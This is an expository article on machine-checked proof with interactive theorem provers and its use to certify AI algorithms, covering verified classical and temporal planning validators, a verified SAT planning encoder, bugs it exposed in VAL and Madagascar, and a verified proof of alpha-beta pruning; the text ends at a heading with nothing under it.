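# Interactive theorem provers and the certification of AI systems

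## What a machine-checked proof says about an AI system

An interactive theorem prover is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The user states definitions and a claim in a formal language and supplies the main steps of an argument. The program fills in the small steps and confirms that every step follows from the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians use provers on proofs too long to check reliably by eye, and computer scientists use them to prove that software meets its requirements. Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best-known provers.

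The theorem prover Isabelle dates from the 1980s and has long been used outside AI. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019), a history by three of its developers, lists among its uses the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, and of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. Within AI, researchers have applied provers to planning, search and decision algorithms, and more recently to neural networks. "Certifying" an AI system can mean checking a mathematical proof about it or granting it an authority's approval. Some standards require a proof before approval, as the Common Criteria for computer security do at their highest assurance level, according to *Provably Secure Networks* (2017).

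### How a prover checks a proof

In Isabelle's proof language, a user can prove that "A and B" implies "B and A" by assuming "A and B", stating the goal "B and A", and then deriving B and A separately from the assumption. Isabelle finds the rule of logic that justifies each line. In serious proofs, the user leaves much larger gaps between steps. In *Interactive Theorem Provers*, Abdulaziz (2024) describes how the user gives relatively high-level steps, automated provers search for the low-level steps between them, and the system checks the completed proof against the axioms.

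That search takes a lot of complicated code, which will have bugs, so provers let only one small component, the kernel, accept a theorem. Paulson and colleagues describe this design, which comes from Edinburgh LCF, a prover of the 1970s. Robin Milner defined a data type whose values are theorems, and only the inference rules of the logic can produce such a value. One rule, for example, takes a theorem of the form "for all x, P(x)" and a term a, and returns the theorem "P(a)"; if its input has any other form, it raises an error. The programming language's type checker stops the rest of the system from making a theorem any other way. Milner also wanted to save memory, because his early experiments kept running out of it. With this design, the computer could keep the statement of a theorem and discard the proof.

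Even tactics, the everyday tools for making progress on a proof, lie outside the kernel. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of smaller goals that should suffice for it, plus a function that should assemble the theorem once the user has proved those goals. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) points out that if the tactic is faulty, the function fails to produce the theorem, and the user gets an error message rather than a false theorem.

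Lean works somewhat differently. Its kernel checks a stored proof object, which Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) describe as an untrusted proof term. Other programs can therefore check the same object. The Lean project's slides (Lean, 2026) list independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself, alongside the C++ reference kernel. Such safeguards reduce the risk of a false theorem but do not remove it. Provers including Isabelle and Lean have had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges.

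The kernel checks the whole proof, so it does not matter who wrote it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a Rocq proof about xv6, a small operating system. The team did not have to inspect the proofs that its AI agents wrote, but people still had to judge whether the final theorem was worth proving.

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a cryptographic library in which one branch depends on the bits of a secret key. The outputs are right and the tests pass, but the running time leaks the key. An attempt to prove that the running time is constant would expose the fault. A model checker explores the states that a model of the system can reach and, when a property fails, returns the run that led to the failure. It needs no proof steps from the user, but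 it generally needs a finite set of states or a bound on the search. Fully automatic verifiers pass the claim to a solver, which returns success or failure. De Moura objects that a bare failure gives a person or an AI agent nothing to work with, and that proofs of this kind often break when the solver changes. He is the chief architect of Lean, so he has a stake in the comparison. An interactive prover requires more work from its user but can handle claims about inputs of every size. These methods can also be combined. Isabelle, for example, includes Nitpick, which uses a SAT solver to look for counterexamples to a claim. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true.

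### What "correct" means for a sorting function

A proof of correctness is always relative to a specification, the formal statement of what a program is supposed to do. Suppose that a function f is to sort lists of numbers, and that its designer writes:

> For every list l, f(l) is in increasing order.

A function that returns the empty list whatever its input satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The proof takes a line or so, the kernel accepts it, and the function is useless. The designer might then add that f(l) must have the same members as l. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for the verification language F*, uses this version and concedes that it is a bit weak. Given the list [2, 1, 2], f could return [1, 2], which is in order and has the same members. The usual definition closes this hole as well:

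> For every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is in increasing order.

A permutation of a list contains the same elements, each the same number of times. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* uses permutations to define a correct sorting algorithm, and so does *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026).

The proof for insertion sort is short. The function leaves an empty list alone. For any other list, it sorts everything after the first element, then inserts that element where it belongs in the sorted result. The user proves two lemmas, that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list and that insertion neither loses nor duplicates anything. The theorem then follows by induction on the length of the list. The kernel checks a finite proof, but the theorem covers infinitely many lists, including ones no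 tester would have thought to try.

No proof can establish that the specification is the right one, because the requirement begins as an idea in somebody's head. *Insertion Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It recommends stating the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent, which catches slips but misses any misunderstanding that both versions share. The definitions a specification relies on need the same scrutiny. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a report on a project in Lean, considers a prover whose definition of integer multiplication does not represent multiplication. A theorem about products would then be valid but would describe a different operation.

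The same difficulty arises in production software. De Moura reports that an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level and for every input below a size limit. But a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy this property, so the proof doesn't show that the Lean code handles zlib's format. The evidence for that comes largely from the library's existing test suite, which the code passed.

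Soundness means that every answer a program gives is right according to the specification. This is enough for a sorting function, which always returns a list. But many AI programs may also answer "none", as a planner does when it reports that no plan exists, and a planner that always answers "none" never offers a wrong plan. Completeness rules this out by requiring the program to find or accept a right answer whenever one exists.

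Abdulaziz and colleagues needed both properties to verify an algorithm for matching. A matching is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share an endpoint, and is typically used for problems such as pairing workers with jobs. To find the largest matching, the algorithm looks for an augmenting path, which starts and ends at unmatched points and alternates between edges outside and inside the current matching. Swapping which of the path's edges are in the matching makes it one edge larger. The search for paths must be sound, because a swap along a wrong path could produce a set of edges that is no longer a matching, and complete, because the algorithm could otherwise stop before it finds the largest one.

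### From the algorithm to the machine

The same verification illustrates refinement, which replaces an abstract algorithm with a more concrete and usually faster one and proves that the two agree. Abdulaziz and colleagues first assumed only that some sound and complete path search existed, and proved the matching algorithm correct on that assumption. They then supplied a search, Jack Edmonds's method of shrinking certain odd cycles to a single point, and proved it sound and complete. This search relied on a function for finding such cycles, which they specified at the next stage. At each stage they could concentrate on one idea and leave the rest abstract.

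Refinement can also change how a program stores its data. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes a tool in Isabelle that replaces lists with arrays and natural numbers with 64-bit integers, and proves that the replacement is faithful. The project's chain of programs ends in LLVM, an intermediate language into which compilers translate C and Rust. Since every program in the chain implements the one before it, the last satisfies the original specification. For sorting, one could prove insertion sort correct on lists and then prove that a faster method on arrays returns the same results. De Moura recommends the general shortcut of using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one.

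A further step, code generation, automatically translates definitions in the prover into a program that runs. Isabelle can translate suitable definitions into Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala. When Paulson and colleagues wrote in 2019, the core of its main code generator had only a pen-and-paper proof of correctness, and they counted the generator among the components that users must trust. They also described an alternative by Lars Hupel that targets CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. This alternative still left a gap, because the compiler was verified in a different prover, HOL4.

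The trusted base is everything that has not been proved but must be right for the guarantee to hold. For a generated sorting program, it includes the kernel, the code generator, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. The xv6 team reasoned about the bytes of the compiled system, so it did not need to trust the C compiler. Its trusted base still includes the Rocq checker and a model of the RISC-V hardware, down to the shared memory and peripheral devices. A convenience feature can enlarge the base with little notice. In Lean, the command native_decide lets a user settle a claim by running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof whose list of axioms includes the one native_decide adds.

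### The case for provers in AI

Mohammad Abdulaziz, a computer scientist at King's College London, argued for this approach in a talk to AI researchers at the 2024 AAAI conference. He said that other areas of computing have used interactive provers more than any other method to build software that is correct by construction, meaning that the proof accompanies the program from the start, and that AI could do the same. He added that verification finds bugs in stable AI tools that are decades old, and that formal work on a difficult algorithm tends to produce new mathematical insight. His examples come from his own projects, including a verified validator for classical planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions from a known start to a goal when every action has a fixed, known effect.

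His work with Mehlhorn and Nipkow is a small, well-documented example of each benefit, although it concerns graph software rather than an AI system. The software, LEDA, is a library of algorithms begun in 1989. One of its programs checks whether a proposed matching is the largest possible. The developers had considered their checkers so simple that they were obviously correct. When they tried to verify this one, they discovered that it never tested whether the edges of the matching belonged to the graph.

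The insight concerned Berge's lemma, which states that a matching is the largest possible exactly when no augmenting path exists. The standard proof compares a matching with a larger one and shows that the edges belonging to only one of the two form isolated points, paths and cycles. It then shows that any piece with more edges from the larger matching must be a path, and that such a piece exists. Abdulaziz and colleagues noticed that they could show directly that a suitable piece exists and forms a path, without classifying all the others. They found this shorter proof mainly because they wanted less to formalise. The gain is modest because the result was already known, but it is plausible that formalisation leads to better proofs, since having to write out every step gives people a strong reason to look for a simpler argument.

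Abdulaziz cites an estimate that the number of proof lines grows with the square of the number of program lines, so a program ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much proof. Making the verified program as fast as an optimised, unverified one takes still more work. The difference in speed varies widely. Paulson and colleagues mention a verified model checker that was 10 to 50 times slower than the established tool SPIN, but also a verified checker for the output of SAT solvers that was twice as fast as the standard unverified one.

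The amount of mathematics behind AI algorithms adds another difficulty. To prove anything about planning under uncertainty, a team must first build, inside the prover, theories of probability, functional analysis and Markov decision processes (models of repeated choice in which actions have random outcomes and rewards). Researchers developed most existing methods for operating systems and security, which seldom require such theories. The effort involved helps to explain why mostly research projects use formal verification, as Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction*. That effort may be falling. With AI agents, the xv6 team produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days for a system of 6,657 lines.

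Abdulaziz's published text is a one-page outline, and its evidence is a selection of his own successes. It does not show what share of old tools passed verification without a defect, or whether spending the same months on testing would have found the same bugs. The argument that provers are feasible for some AI algorithms is better supported, because the finished proofs exist.

### Algorithm, program and learned model

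All of Abdulaziz's examples concern algorithms or the software that implements them, but what people ordinarily call "the AI" may be neither. An algorithm is a method, such as Edmonds's way of finding matchings, with an exact definition that a user can write into a prover. A program is code in a particular language, and a proof about the algorithm does not automatically apply to it. For LEDA, Abdulaziz and colleagues say they verified a manual translation of the checker, not the original C++ code.

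A learned model, such as a neural network, is a function whose parameters come from training on data. The network's arithmetic is simple to define and implement, but whether it labels a picture a dog or a wolf depends on the parameters, often millions of numbers that no person chose. A proof that the code performs this arithmetic correctly would hold equally well for a carefully trained network and for one with random parameters.

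Learned models are also hard to specify. Two short conditions define a sorted list, but nobody has a comparable definition of "this image contains a pedestrian", so a proof about a vision network has to cover some narrower property. De Moura remarks that a specification for a medical device or an AI safety monitor encodes values, which raises the question of who decides what "correct" means.

Between what people want and what a system does there are six links, each of which can fail while the others hold.

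| Link | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The formal statement captures what people want | "In increasing order" permits a function that always returns the empty list |
| Specification to algorithm | The method satisfies the statement on every permitted input | A path search overlooks a path that exists |
| Algorithm to program | The code computes what the method prescribes | A programmer leaves out a test when writing the code |
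| Program to running machine | Compiler, operating system and hardware execute the code faithfully | The compiler produces wrong instructions |
| Model of the world to world | The description that the system works from fits its surroundings | A robot's plan assumes that a door is unlocked |
| Training procedure to trained model | The parameters that come out of training produce the behaviour people want | Training runs exactly as designed and yields a network that misreads road signs |

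A sorting function depends only on the links from intention to running machine. A planner also depends on its model of the world, because a plan that is valid under its description of actions and their effects can still fail in reality. A system that contains a neural network depends on the link from training to trained model as well. These distinctions are not perfectly sharp. The xv6 proof extends to individual machine instructions but relies on a model of the processor, so engineers still have to check by measurement whether the real chip matches that model.

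## Planning software proved correct and compared with unverified planners

Classical planning is well suited to machine-checked proof because correctness has an exact definition. A plan is correct if its actions reach the goal. Planners are large programs tuned for speed, and their plans can be too long to check by hand, so researchers use separate programs called validators to check whether a proposed plan solves a given problem. Most planning competitions use VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004.

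A faulty validator gives false confidence, and the many optimisations in VAL's C++ code make it hard to inspect. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, in Common Lisp to keep the code close to the definition of planning, but it runs much more slowly. Abdulaziz and Lammich wanted a validator that was both clear and fast. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018) describes how they wrote one in Isabelle/HOL, proved it correct and compared it with VAL and INVAL. Abdulaziz later applied the same method with Friedrich Kurz to the search for plans, and with Lukas Koller to plans whose actions take time.

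### What counts as a plan

Planners read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain declares types of objects, predicates that can be true of those objects, and action schemas, which are templates with blanks for objects. A problem lists the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal. Filling the blanks of a schema with objects of the right types gives a ground action, such as moving a particular robot from the hall to the office.

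Abdulaziz and Lammich represent a state as a set of facts, each of which is a predicate applied to objects, for example (at robot hall). Any fact missing from the set counts as false. Preconditions can therefore use "not", "or", "implies" and "equals" and still have a definite truth value in every state. An action is enabled when the current state satisfies its precondition. Its effect consists of some facts to delete and some to add:

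> new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

An action deletes facts before it adds them, so a fact on both its delete and add lists ends up true. Haslum and Correa (2024) call this PDDL's delete-before-add semantics. The order matters if, for example, a plan includes driving a truck from the depot to the depot. The action deletes the truck's location and then adds it back, whereas the opposite order would leave the truck with no location.

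Recursion extends this to whole plans. The empty plan leads from a state only to that state. A longer plan leads from state M to state M′ if its first action is enabled in M and the remaining actions lead from the resulting state to M′. A plan is valid if all its actions have arguments of the right types and it leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal.

For example, a robot in a hall might need to reach an office behind a closed door. The initial state is {(at robot hall), (closed door)}, and the goal is (at robot office). The action *open* requires both initial facts and deletes (closed door). The action *move* requires (at robot hall) and not (closed door); it deletes (at robot hall) and adds (at robot office). In the plan [open, move], the initial state meets the requirements of *open*, which leaves {(at robot hall)}. *Move* is then enabled because (at robot hall)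 is present and (closed door) is absent. It produces {(at robot office)}, which satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. The plan [move, open] fails at its first action because (closed door) is still in the state.

The full definition of a valid plan takes about 50 lines in Isabelle. Abdulaziz and Lammich counted 163 lines for the corresponding part of INVAL and 224 for VAL, though they call the comparison only indicative because the three tools support different features. The Isabelle definition can be so short because it doesn't have to be executable, so it can refer to the set of all facts with some property without explaining how to compute it.

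A short definition can still be wrong, so Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved theorems about the definition itself, which they call sanity checks. One shows that treating missing facts as false makes no difference to formulas without negation, implication or equality. Another shows that a well-typed plan never leads to a malformed state, such as one that contains an undeclared predicate or applies a predicate to the wrong type of object. The most demanding check concerns an older account of planning by Vladimir Lifschitz, in which a state assigns true or false to every possible fact and an action is a function from states to states. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that this account can reproduce every step of theirs, then extended the result to typed action schemas. They concede that a person still has to read the theorem statements and judge whether they mean what they should.

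Abdulaziz and Lammich also found that one feature of PDDL had no settled meaning. The grammar lets a user declare a type whose parent is "either" of two others, but existing validators seemed to interpret such declarations differently, so Abdulaziz and Lammich left them out of their formalisation.

### From the definition to a fast checker

In the specification, the validator accepts a problem and a plan when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Isabelle cannot turn this directly into a program, because it relies on abstract sets and on relations such as "reachable through any number of subtype links". Abdulaziz and Lammich used refinement to close the gap. They replaced the subtype relation with a depth-first search over a table that the program computes once. They also merged the test of an action's precondition with the application of its effect, so that the program fills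 in each schema once instead of twice. An existing Isabelle library then replaced the abstract sets with balanced search trees automatically. At the end they proved that, for every problem P and every list of actions π:

> check_plan(P, π) reports success if and only if P is well formed and π is a valid plan for P.

The checker is therefore both sound and complete. A reader who wants to rely on it needs to read only the definitions on the right-hand side and can ignore the search trees and the merged tests.

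The theorem applies to a fragment of PDDL that includes types, constants, equality, negation, disjunction and action costs. Abdulaziz and Lammich say this is enough for the vast majority of the benchmarks from the International Planning Competition. VAL accepts much more of the language. Its documentation, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, describes support for facts that follow from other facts by rules, and for quantities that change continuously over time. The 2018 validator cannot replace VAL for problems that use these features.

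### Crashes and wrong verdicts in VAL and INVAL

Abdulaziz and Lammich generated Standard ML code from the proved checker and ran all three validators on competition problems from 27 domains, using plans from the widely used planner Fast Downward. The verified program was much faster than INVAL in every domain and roughly comparable with VAL. In the visitall domain, where all three tools accepted the same 70 plans, the verified program's slowest check took about two and a half times as long as VAL's, and INVAL's took almost 40 times as long as the verified program's. In logistics, the verified program's slowest check took half as long as VAL's. Abdulaziz and Lammich reached these speeds over several rounds of measuring where the program was slow and changing both the code and its proof.

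VAL crashed with a segmentation fault, an illegal memory access, on 111 instances. In seven domains it accepted fewer plans than the other two tools, and the shortfalls add up to 111. The crashes make VAL incomplete in practice, since it gives no verdict on some correct plans. They also make speeds harder to compare. In the nomystery domain, VAL's slowest check took an eighth as long as the verified program's, but VAL accepted 37 plans and the verified program 50, so VAL may have crashed on the hardest ones.

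The more serious defect is that VAL can confuse two different facts when it checks a precondition, though this did not show up on the competition problems. For example, given a predicate P and objects named OA, OB, O and AOB, the facts (P OA OB) and (P O AOB) are different, but both become POAOB when the spaces are removed. Suppose that an action requires (P OA OB), that the current state contains only (P O AOB), and that the action would achieve the goal. The action is not enabled under the definition, so a plan that applies it is wrong, but VAL treats the precondition as satisfied. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this confusion to construct wrong plans that VAL reports as valid.

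Abdulaziz and Lammich found two further bugs outside the competition set. VAL sometimes rejects a valid plan that contains an action without preconditions. INVAL runs forever on a domain whose types depend on each other in a circle when its type checker is on. They reported all these bugs to the relevant bug trackers.

The confusion of facts occurs only with an unlucky choice of names, which helps to explain how it survived years of competitions. A proof has to cover those names too, because the theorem applies to every well-formed problem. The confusion is therefore the best evidence in the study for verification over testing. The 111 crashes are weaker evidence, because they occurred on standard benchmarks and anyone who ran VAL on the same plans could have seen them. Ordinary use also reveals faults in VAL. A Fast Downward developer noted on that project's issue tracker that he had reported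 one by email in July 2014 and received a corrected version, 4.2.10.

Any second validator, verified or not, would have produced disagreements with VAL. The proof helps settle which program is wrong, because any error in the verified validator must lie in its definitions or in an unproved part. One disagreement was of this kind. In a problem from the woodworking domain, VAL and INVAL accepted an empty list of objects before a type name, while the verified validator required at least one object. No theorem could have settled this disagreement, but the published grammar supports the stricter reading.

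VAL's results now also matter outside planning competitions. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, counts any plan that passes VAL as correct in its standard plan-generation tasks. If VAL accepted an invalid plan there, the model would get credit for it.

### Turning a planning problem into a formula

A validator can check a plan, but it can't check a planner's claim that no plan exists. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) verified a component that covers both answers. The component is part of SAT-based planning, a method that Kautz and Selman introduced in 1992. The planner chooses a horizon h, the maximum number of time steps. It then writes a formula that has a satisfying assignment of true and false values exactly when a plan fits within the horizon, and passes it to a SAT solver. If the solver finds no such assignment, the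 planner tries a larger horizon.

Abdulaziz and Kurz illustrate the method with a robot that must get from room 0 to room 1 and has a single action, *move*. With a horizon of 1, the formula needs a variable for each room at each time. Call them A0 and A1 for "the robot is in room 0" at times 0 and 1, and B0 and B1 for "the robot is in room 1" at the same times. One more variable, M, represents the decision to move. The formula combines four kinds of condition:

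- The start requires A0 and not B0.
- The goal requires B1 and not A1.
- If M is true, the robot must be in room 0 and not in room 1 at time 0, and the reverse at time 1.
- If the robot has left room 0 or entered room 1 between the two times, M must be true. No action can take it into room 0 or out of room 1, so the formula forbids those changes.

Conditions of the last kind, called frame axioms, ensure that a fact changes only when some action changes it. Without them, the solver could make M false and still place the robot in room 1. The axioms force M to be true, and the decoder translates the assignment back into the plan [move]. If the horizon were 0, the start and the goal would both describe time 0 and contradict each other, so the solver would correctly report that no plan of that length exists.

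The encoding also allows several actions in one time step, provided that none of them makes false a fact that another needs. Such actions work in any order, so the decoder can list them one after another. Because actions can share steps, the formula is smaller, and a plan may contain more actions than the horizon has steps.

A real planning file is a long way from a formula of this kind. Abdulaziz and Kurz divided the distance into stages, as the developers of verified compilers do, and proved each stage correct separately. Their input is the file that Fast Downward's translator writes, in which a variable such as the robot's location can have many values. They convert this into a cleaner mathematical form, replace each many-valued variable with several true/false ones, build the formula, and finally write the formula as lists of integers, the format that SAT solvers read. Combining the theorems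 for all the stages gives a guarantee about the whole chain, for every valid problem P and every horizon h:

Soundness means that if an assignment satisfies the formula for a planning problem P and a length limit h, the decoder turns it into a plan for P. Completeness means that if P has a plan of at most h actions, some assignment satisfies the formula.

Completeness implies that if no assignment satisfies the formula, then P has no plan of at most h actions. Longer plans may still exist, and ruling them out requires either a proved limit on the length of a shortest plan or a different kind of evidence.

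The theorem covers only "valid" problems. The 2021 preprint, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), states the exclusions as theorems about error messages. The encoder rejects a problem only if the problem is malformed, an action has contradictory preconditions, or an action has conditional effects (effects that occur only when an extra condition holds). The decoder can reject its input for the same reasons, or because the assignment does not satisfy the formula. Abdulaziz and Kurz write that they understood the need to exclude conditional effects only while working on the formal proof. An informal proof could easily have missed this assumption.

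The guarantee does not depend on the SAT solver, which is unverified. The decoder checks that the solver's assignment satisfies the formula before producing a plan, and when the solver reports that no assignment exists, a separate verified program checks the solver's evidence. The project took about 17,500 lines of proof for 1,200 lines of generated code.

### Wrong "no plan" answers from Madagascar

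Abdulaziz and Kurz used their encoder as a reference for testing Madagascar, a well-established SAT-based planner by Jussi Rintanen. They took problems from past competitions, had both programs write formulas for horizons of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and for computed upper limits on plan length, and gave the formulas to the SAT solver Kissat. Encoding and solving together could use at most 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. (The preprint gives 4 GB but prints the same results, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.)

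In at least 24 instances, Madagascar produced a formula that no assignment satisfies, although a plan existed within the horizon. All came from variants of the Rovers and PARCPrinter domains. Abdulaziz and Kurz traced the fault to constraints that forbid certain pairs of actions in the same time step. Madagascar added some of these incorrectly, which ruled out valid plans.

A planner with this fault may still find a plan, because it goes on to larger horizons, but the plan may have more steps than necessary. If the horizon is known to be long enough for any solvable problem, the fault would make a solvable problem look unsolvable. Validating plans could not expose the fault, since every plan that Madagascar does return may be valid. A competition that counted only the plans found would show the fault only as a lower score.

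The finding is easy to confirm without trusting Isabelle, because each case has a concrete plan that anyone can check against the problem. But Abdulaziz and Kurz ran Madagascar with one type of encoding and with its invariant generation feature turned off, so their count does not show how often users with other settings would get a wrong answer. The two programs also started from different files, since Madagascar reads PDDL directly.

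The verified encoder's main drawback was its memory use. It builds the entire formula before writing any output, and it often ran out of memory. Across all domains, Kissat found satisfying assignments for 6,103 of Madagascar's formulas and 4,015 of the verified encoder's, and it proved 6,046 and 3,952 unsatisfiable, respectively. The gap was much wider in some domains, such as Transport, where Kissat found assignments for 78 of Madagascar's formulas but only 2 of the verified encoder's. The verified encoder was also about ten times slower than Madagascar's, partly because it stores data in balanced trees where a conventional program would use arrays.

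When the verified encoder did finish its formulas, Kissat solved most of them significantly faster than Madagascar's. Madagascar uses extra variables to keep its formulas short, and Abdulaziz and Kurz suspect that these variables slow the solver, but they did not test this. To reduce memory use, they propose producing the formula piece by piece or generating code in a lower-level language. Neither change would require a new theory of planning, so the memory problem seems to be more an engineering problem than a limit of the method.

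### Plans whose actions take time

Most people already agree on what makes a classical plan valid, but validity is harder to define for timed plans. PDDL 2.1, which Fox and Long defined in 2003, gives an action a duration, separate preconditions and effects for its start and end, and an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout. Discussing this version of the language, McDermott (2003) listed whether a construct could have "any coherent semantics at all" among the considerations for extending PDDL.

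*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) illustrates the difficulties with an example in which somebody has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a match. The match burns for 5 seconds. Mending a fuse takes 2 seconds and requires a free hand at the start and light throughout. If the match is lit at time 0, the person can mend a fuse from 0.5 to 2.5. Mending from 4 to 6 would break the invariant that there is light throughout, because the match goes out at 5.

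If a second fuse needs repair, that repair cannot start at exactly 2.5, when the hand becomes free. The end of the first repair changes a fact that the start of the second depends on, and the definition does not allow two such events at the same instant. Fox and Long required a minimum gap, ε, between them, on the grounds that a computer can compare times only to within some tolerance. VAL takes ε as a setting, so it would reject a second repair that starts at 2.6 if ε is 0.2 but accept the same plan if ε is 0.05.

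*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) requires only that the gap is greater than zero. Its validator calculates with exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance. The paper also simplifies the treatment of invariants. Fox and Long had defined validity by a procedure that inserts artificial actions halfway between consecutive events to check invariants. Abdulaziz and Koller instead list what must be true whenever an action starts or ends: the invariants of running actions and the preconditions of the events at that moment hold, those events do not interfere with each other, and the next state follows from their effects. They proved that this description agrees with a step-by-step definition modelled on Fox and Long's, and that their checker accepts exactly the plans that satisfy it.

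The verified checker and VAL gave the same verdict on every plan that two temporal planners, ITSAT and Temporal Fast Downward, produced for the tested problems from the 2014 competition. The verified checker was consistently slower but never took more than a second. The agreement is mildly reassuring about VAL, but plans from established planners are unlikely to contain the odd, slightly wrong cases in which two readings of the definition would give different verdicts.

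Wang and Abdulaziz changed the definition again in 2025, forbidding an action to overlap with another copy of itself, which the 2022 version allowed. They did so because earlier research had shown that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists if copies may overlap and any gap above zero is enough. Two validators, each proved correct for one of these definitions, could therefore disagree about whether a plan with overlapping copies is valid.

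Planners also have trouble with the official definition. In *Over All, PDDL Semantics is Simultaneously Simple and Hard to Get Right*, Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2026) studied problems that can be solved only if two events happen at exactly the same time. Almost none of the planners that use heuristic state-space search, a common method, can find such plans, which suggests that their search is incomplete under the rules of PDDL 2.1. The crucial detail is how invariants interact with the ban on interfering events. They propose a search strategy that finds the missing plans without significant overhead.

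### Unproved code and unstated facts

All these theorems are about data structures inside a program, but users supply text files. In the 2018 validator, a parser converts the text into the data structure, and a command-line interface passes it to the checker and prints the result. Abdulaziz and Lammich did not prove either part correct. If the parser dropped a precondition, the checker would correctly validate a plan for an easier problem than the one in the file. If the interface mixed up two messages, the user would read "valid" when the checker had found an error. The temporal validator's parser is also unverified, though Abdulaziz and Koller built it with a library that keeps parsers short and readable.

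The size of the SAT encoder's trusted base depends on what the user counts as its input. If that is the output of Fast Downward's translator, only a simple parser comes before the verified code. If it is a PDDL file, the user must also trust the translator, which fills in all the action schemas and works out which facts can never be true at the same time. Abdulaziz and Kurz acknowledge that this makes the trusted base significantly larger.

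Even with a proved parser, the guarantee would apply to the PDDL file, not to the task its author had in mind. If the real door in the robot example is locked, [open, move] is still a valid plan, because the file contains no fact about a lock and no validator can detect the omission.

This gap matters more when a language model writes the file. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes such files, using VAL to find syntax errors and Fast Downward to search for a plan. When Fast Downward finds that the problem has no solution, the agent receives a report of how many facts and actions were reachable and which actions had impossible preconditions. Feedback from the two tools can reveal a missing bracket or a goal that no action achieves. But a file that omits the lock would pass both tools and would be easier to solve than an accurate one.

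## Machine-checked theorems about search and decision algorithms

The verified validator and the verified SAT encoder leave the search for a plan to other programs. Researchers have also proved theorems about search itself. These theorems typically show that an efficient algorithm returns the same answer as an exhaustive method that would be far too slow to run.

### Skipping branches of a game tree

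Game programs represent the possible courses of a two-player game as a tree. Each leaf has a value, which one player, Max, tries to maximize and the other, Min, tries to minimize. To find the minimax value of the tree, a program works up from the leaves, taking the highest value wherever Max moves and the lowest wherever Min moves.

Suppose Max moves at the root and can go left or right, and then Min picks a leaf. The leaves on the left are 3 and 5, so Min would pick 3. The first leaf on the right is 2, so Min could limit Max to 2 or less there. Max can already get 3 on the left, so the remaining leaves on the right cannot change Max's choice to go left. The program skips them and returns 3.

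Alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the late 1950s, does this systematically with two bounds. Bound a is the highest value Max is already sure of, and bound b is the lowest value Min is already sure of. The search begins with a at the lowest possible value and b at the highest. In the example, the left branch raises a to 3. On the right, the leaf 2 lowers b to 2, and the search of that branch stops because b is no longer greater than a.

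Nipkow (2024), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, proved in Isabelle that for every game tree t:

> alphabeta(lowest, highest, t) = minimax(t)

The proof needs a stronger claim about the inside of the tree, where the bounds are tighter and a returned value can be wrong. If one of the skipped leaves were 1, the right branch would really be worth 1, but the search returns 2 for it. Nipkow used a condition that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published in 1975. Whenever a is less than b, the returned value y and the true value x satisfy:

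- If y ≤ a, then x ≤ a.
- If a < y < b, then x = y.
- If y ≥ b, then x ≥ b.

The search of the right branch starts with a = 3 and returns 2, so the true value is at most 3. This bound is enough at the root because Max can already get 3. When a and b are the lowest and highest possible values, the three conditions together imply that y = x.

Nipkow's proofs also clarified how two versions of the algorithm compare. John Fishburn had introduced a "fail-soft" version, which can return a value outside the bounds when the older "fail-hard" version can return only the bound itself. He argued that fail-soft gives tighter information because it satisfies a stronger condition than Knuth and Moore's. Nipkow proved that fail-hard also satisfies the stronger condition, so the condition cannot explain fail-soft's advantage. He proved directly that the fail-soft value is always at least as close to the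 true value as the fail-hard one. A closer value is useful when a program stores results and reaches the same position again by a different sequence of moves.

The main theorem about alpha-beta pruning concerns only the value it returns, so a program that examined every leaf would also satisfy it. *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified* (Nipkow, 2024) gives a real example, which John Hughes derived in a much-cited paper. Hughes's program looked simpler than standard alpha-beta pruning, and Nipkow suspected that it pruned too little. Hughes confirmed this by comparing the two programs with a random testing tool.

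Chess programs rarely search to the end of the game. They stop at a depth limit and estimate who is ahead. The theorem still applies to the shortened tree, but the result is only as accurate as the estimates at its leaves. Reusing stored results also becomes harder to justify, because a value from a shallow search may not be accurate enough for a deeper one. Nipkow verified a version that stores results, but only for searches without a depth limit.

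### Shortest paths and SAT solving

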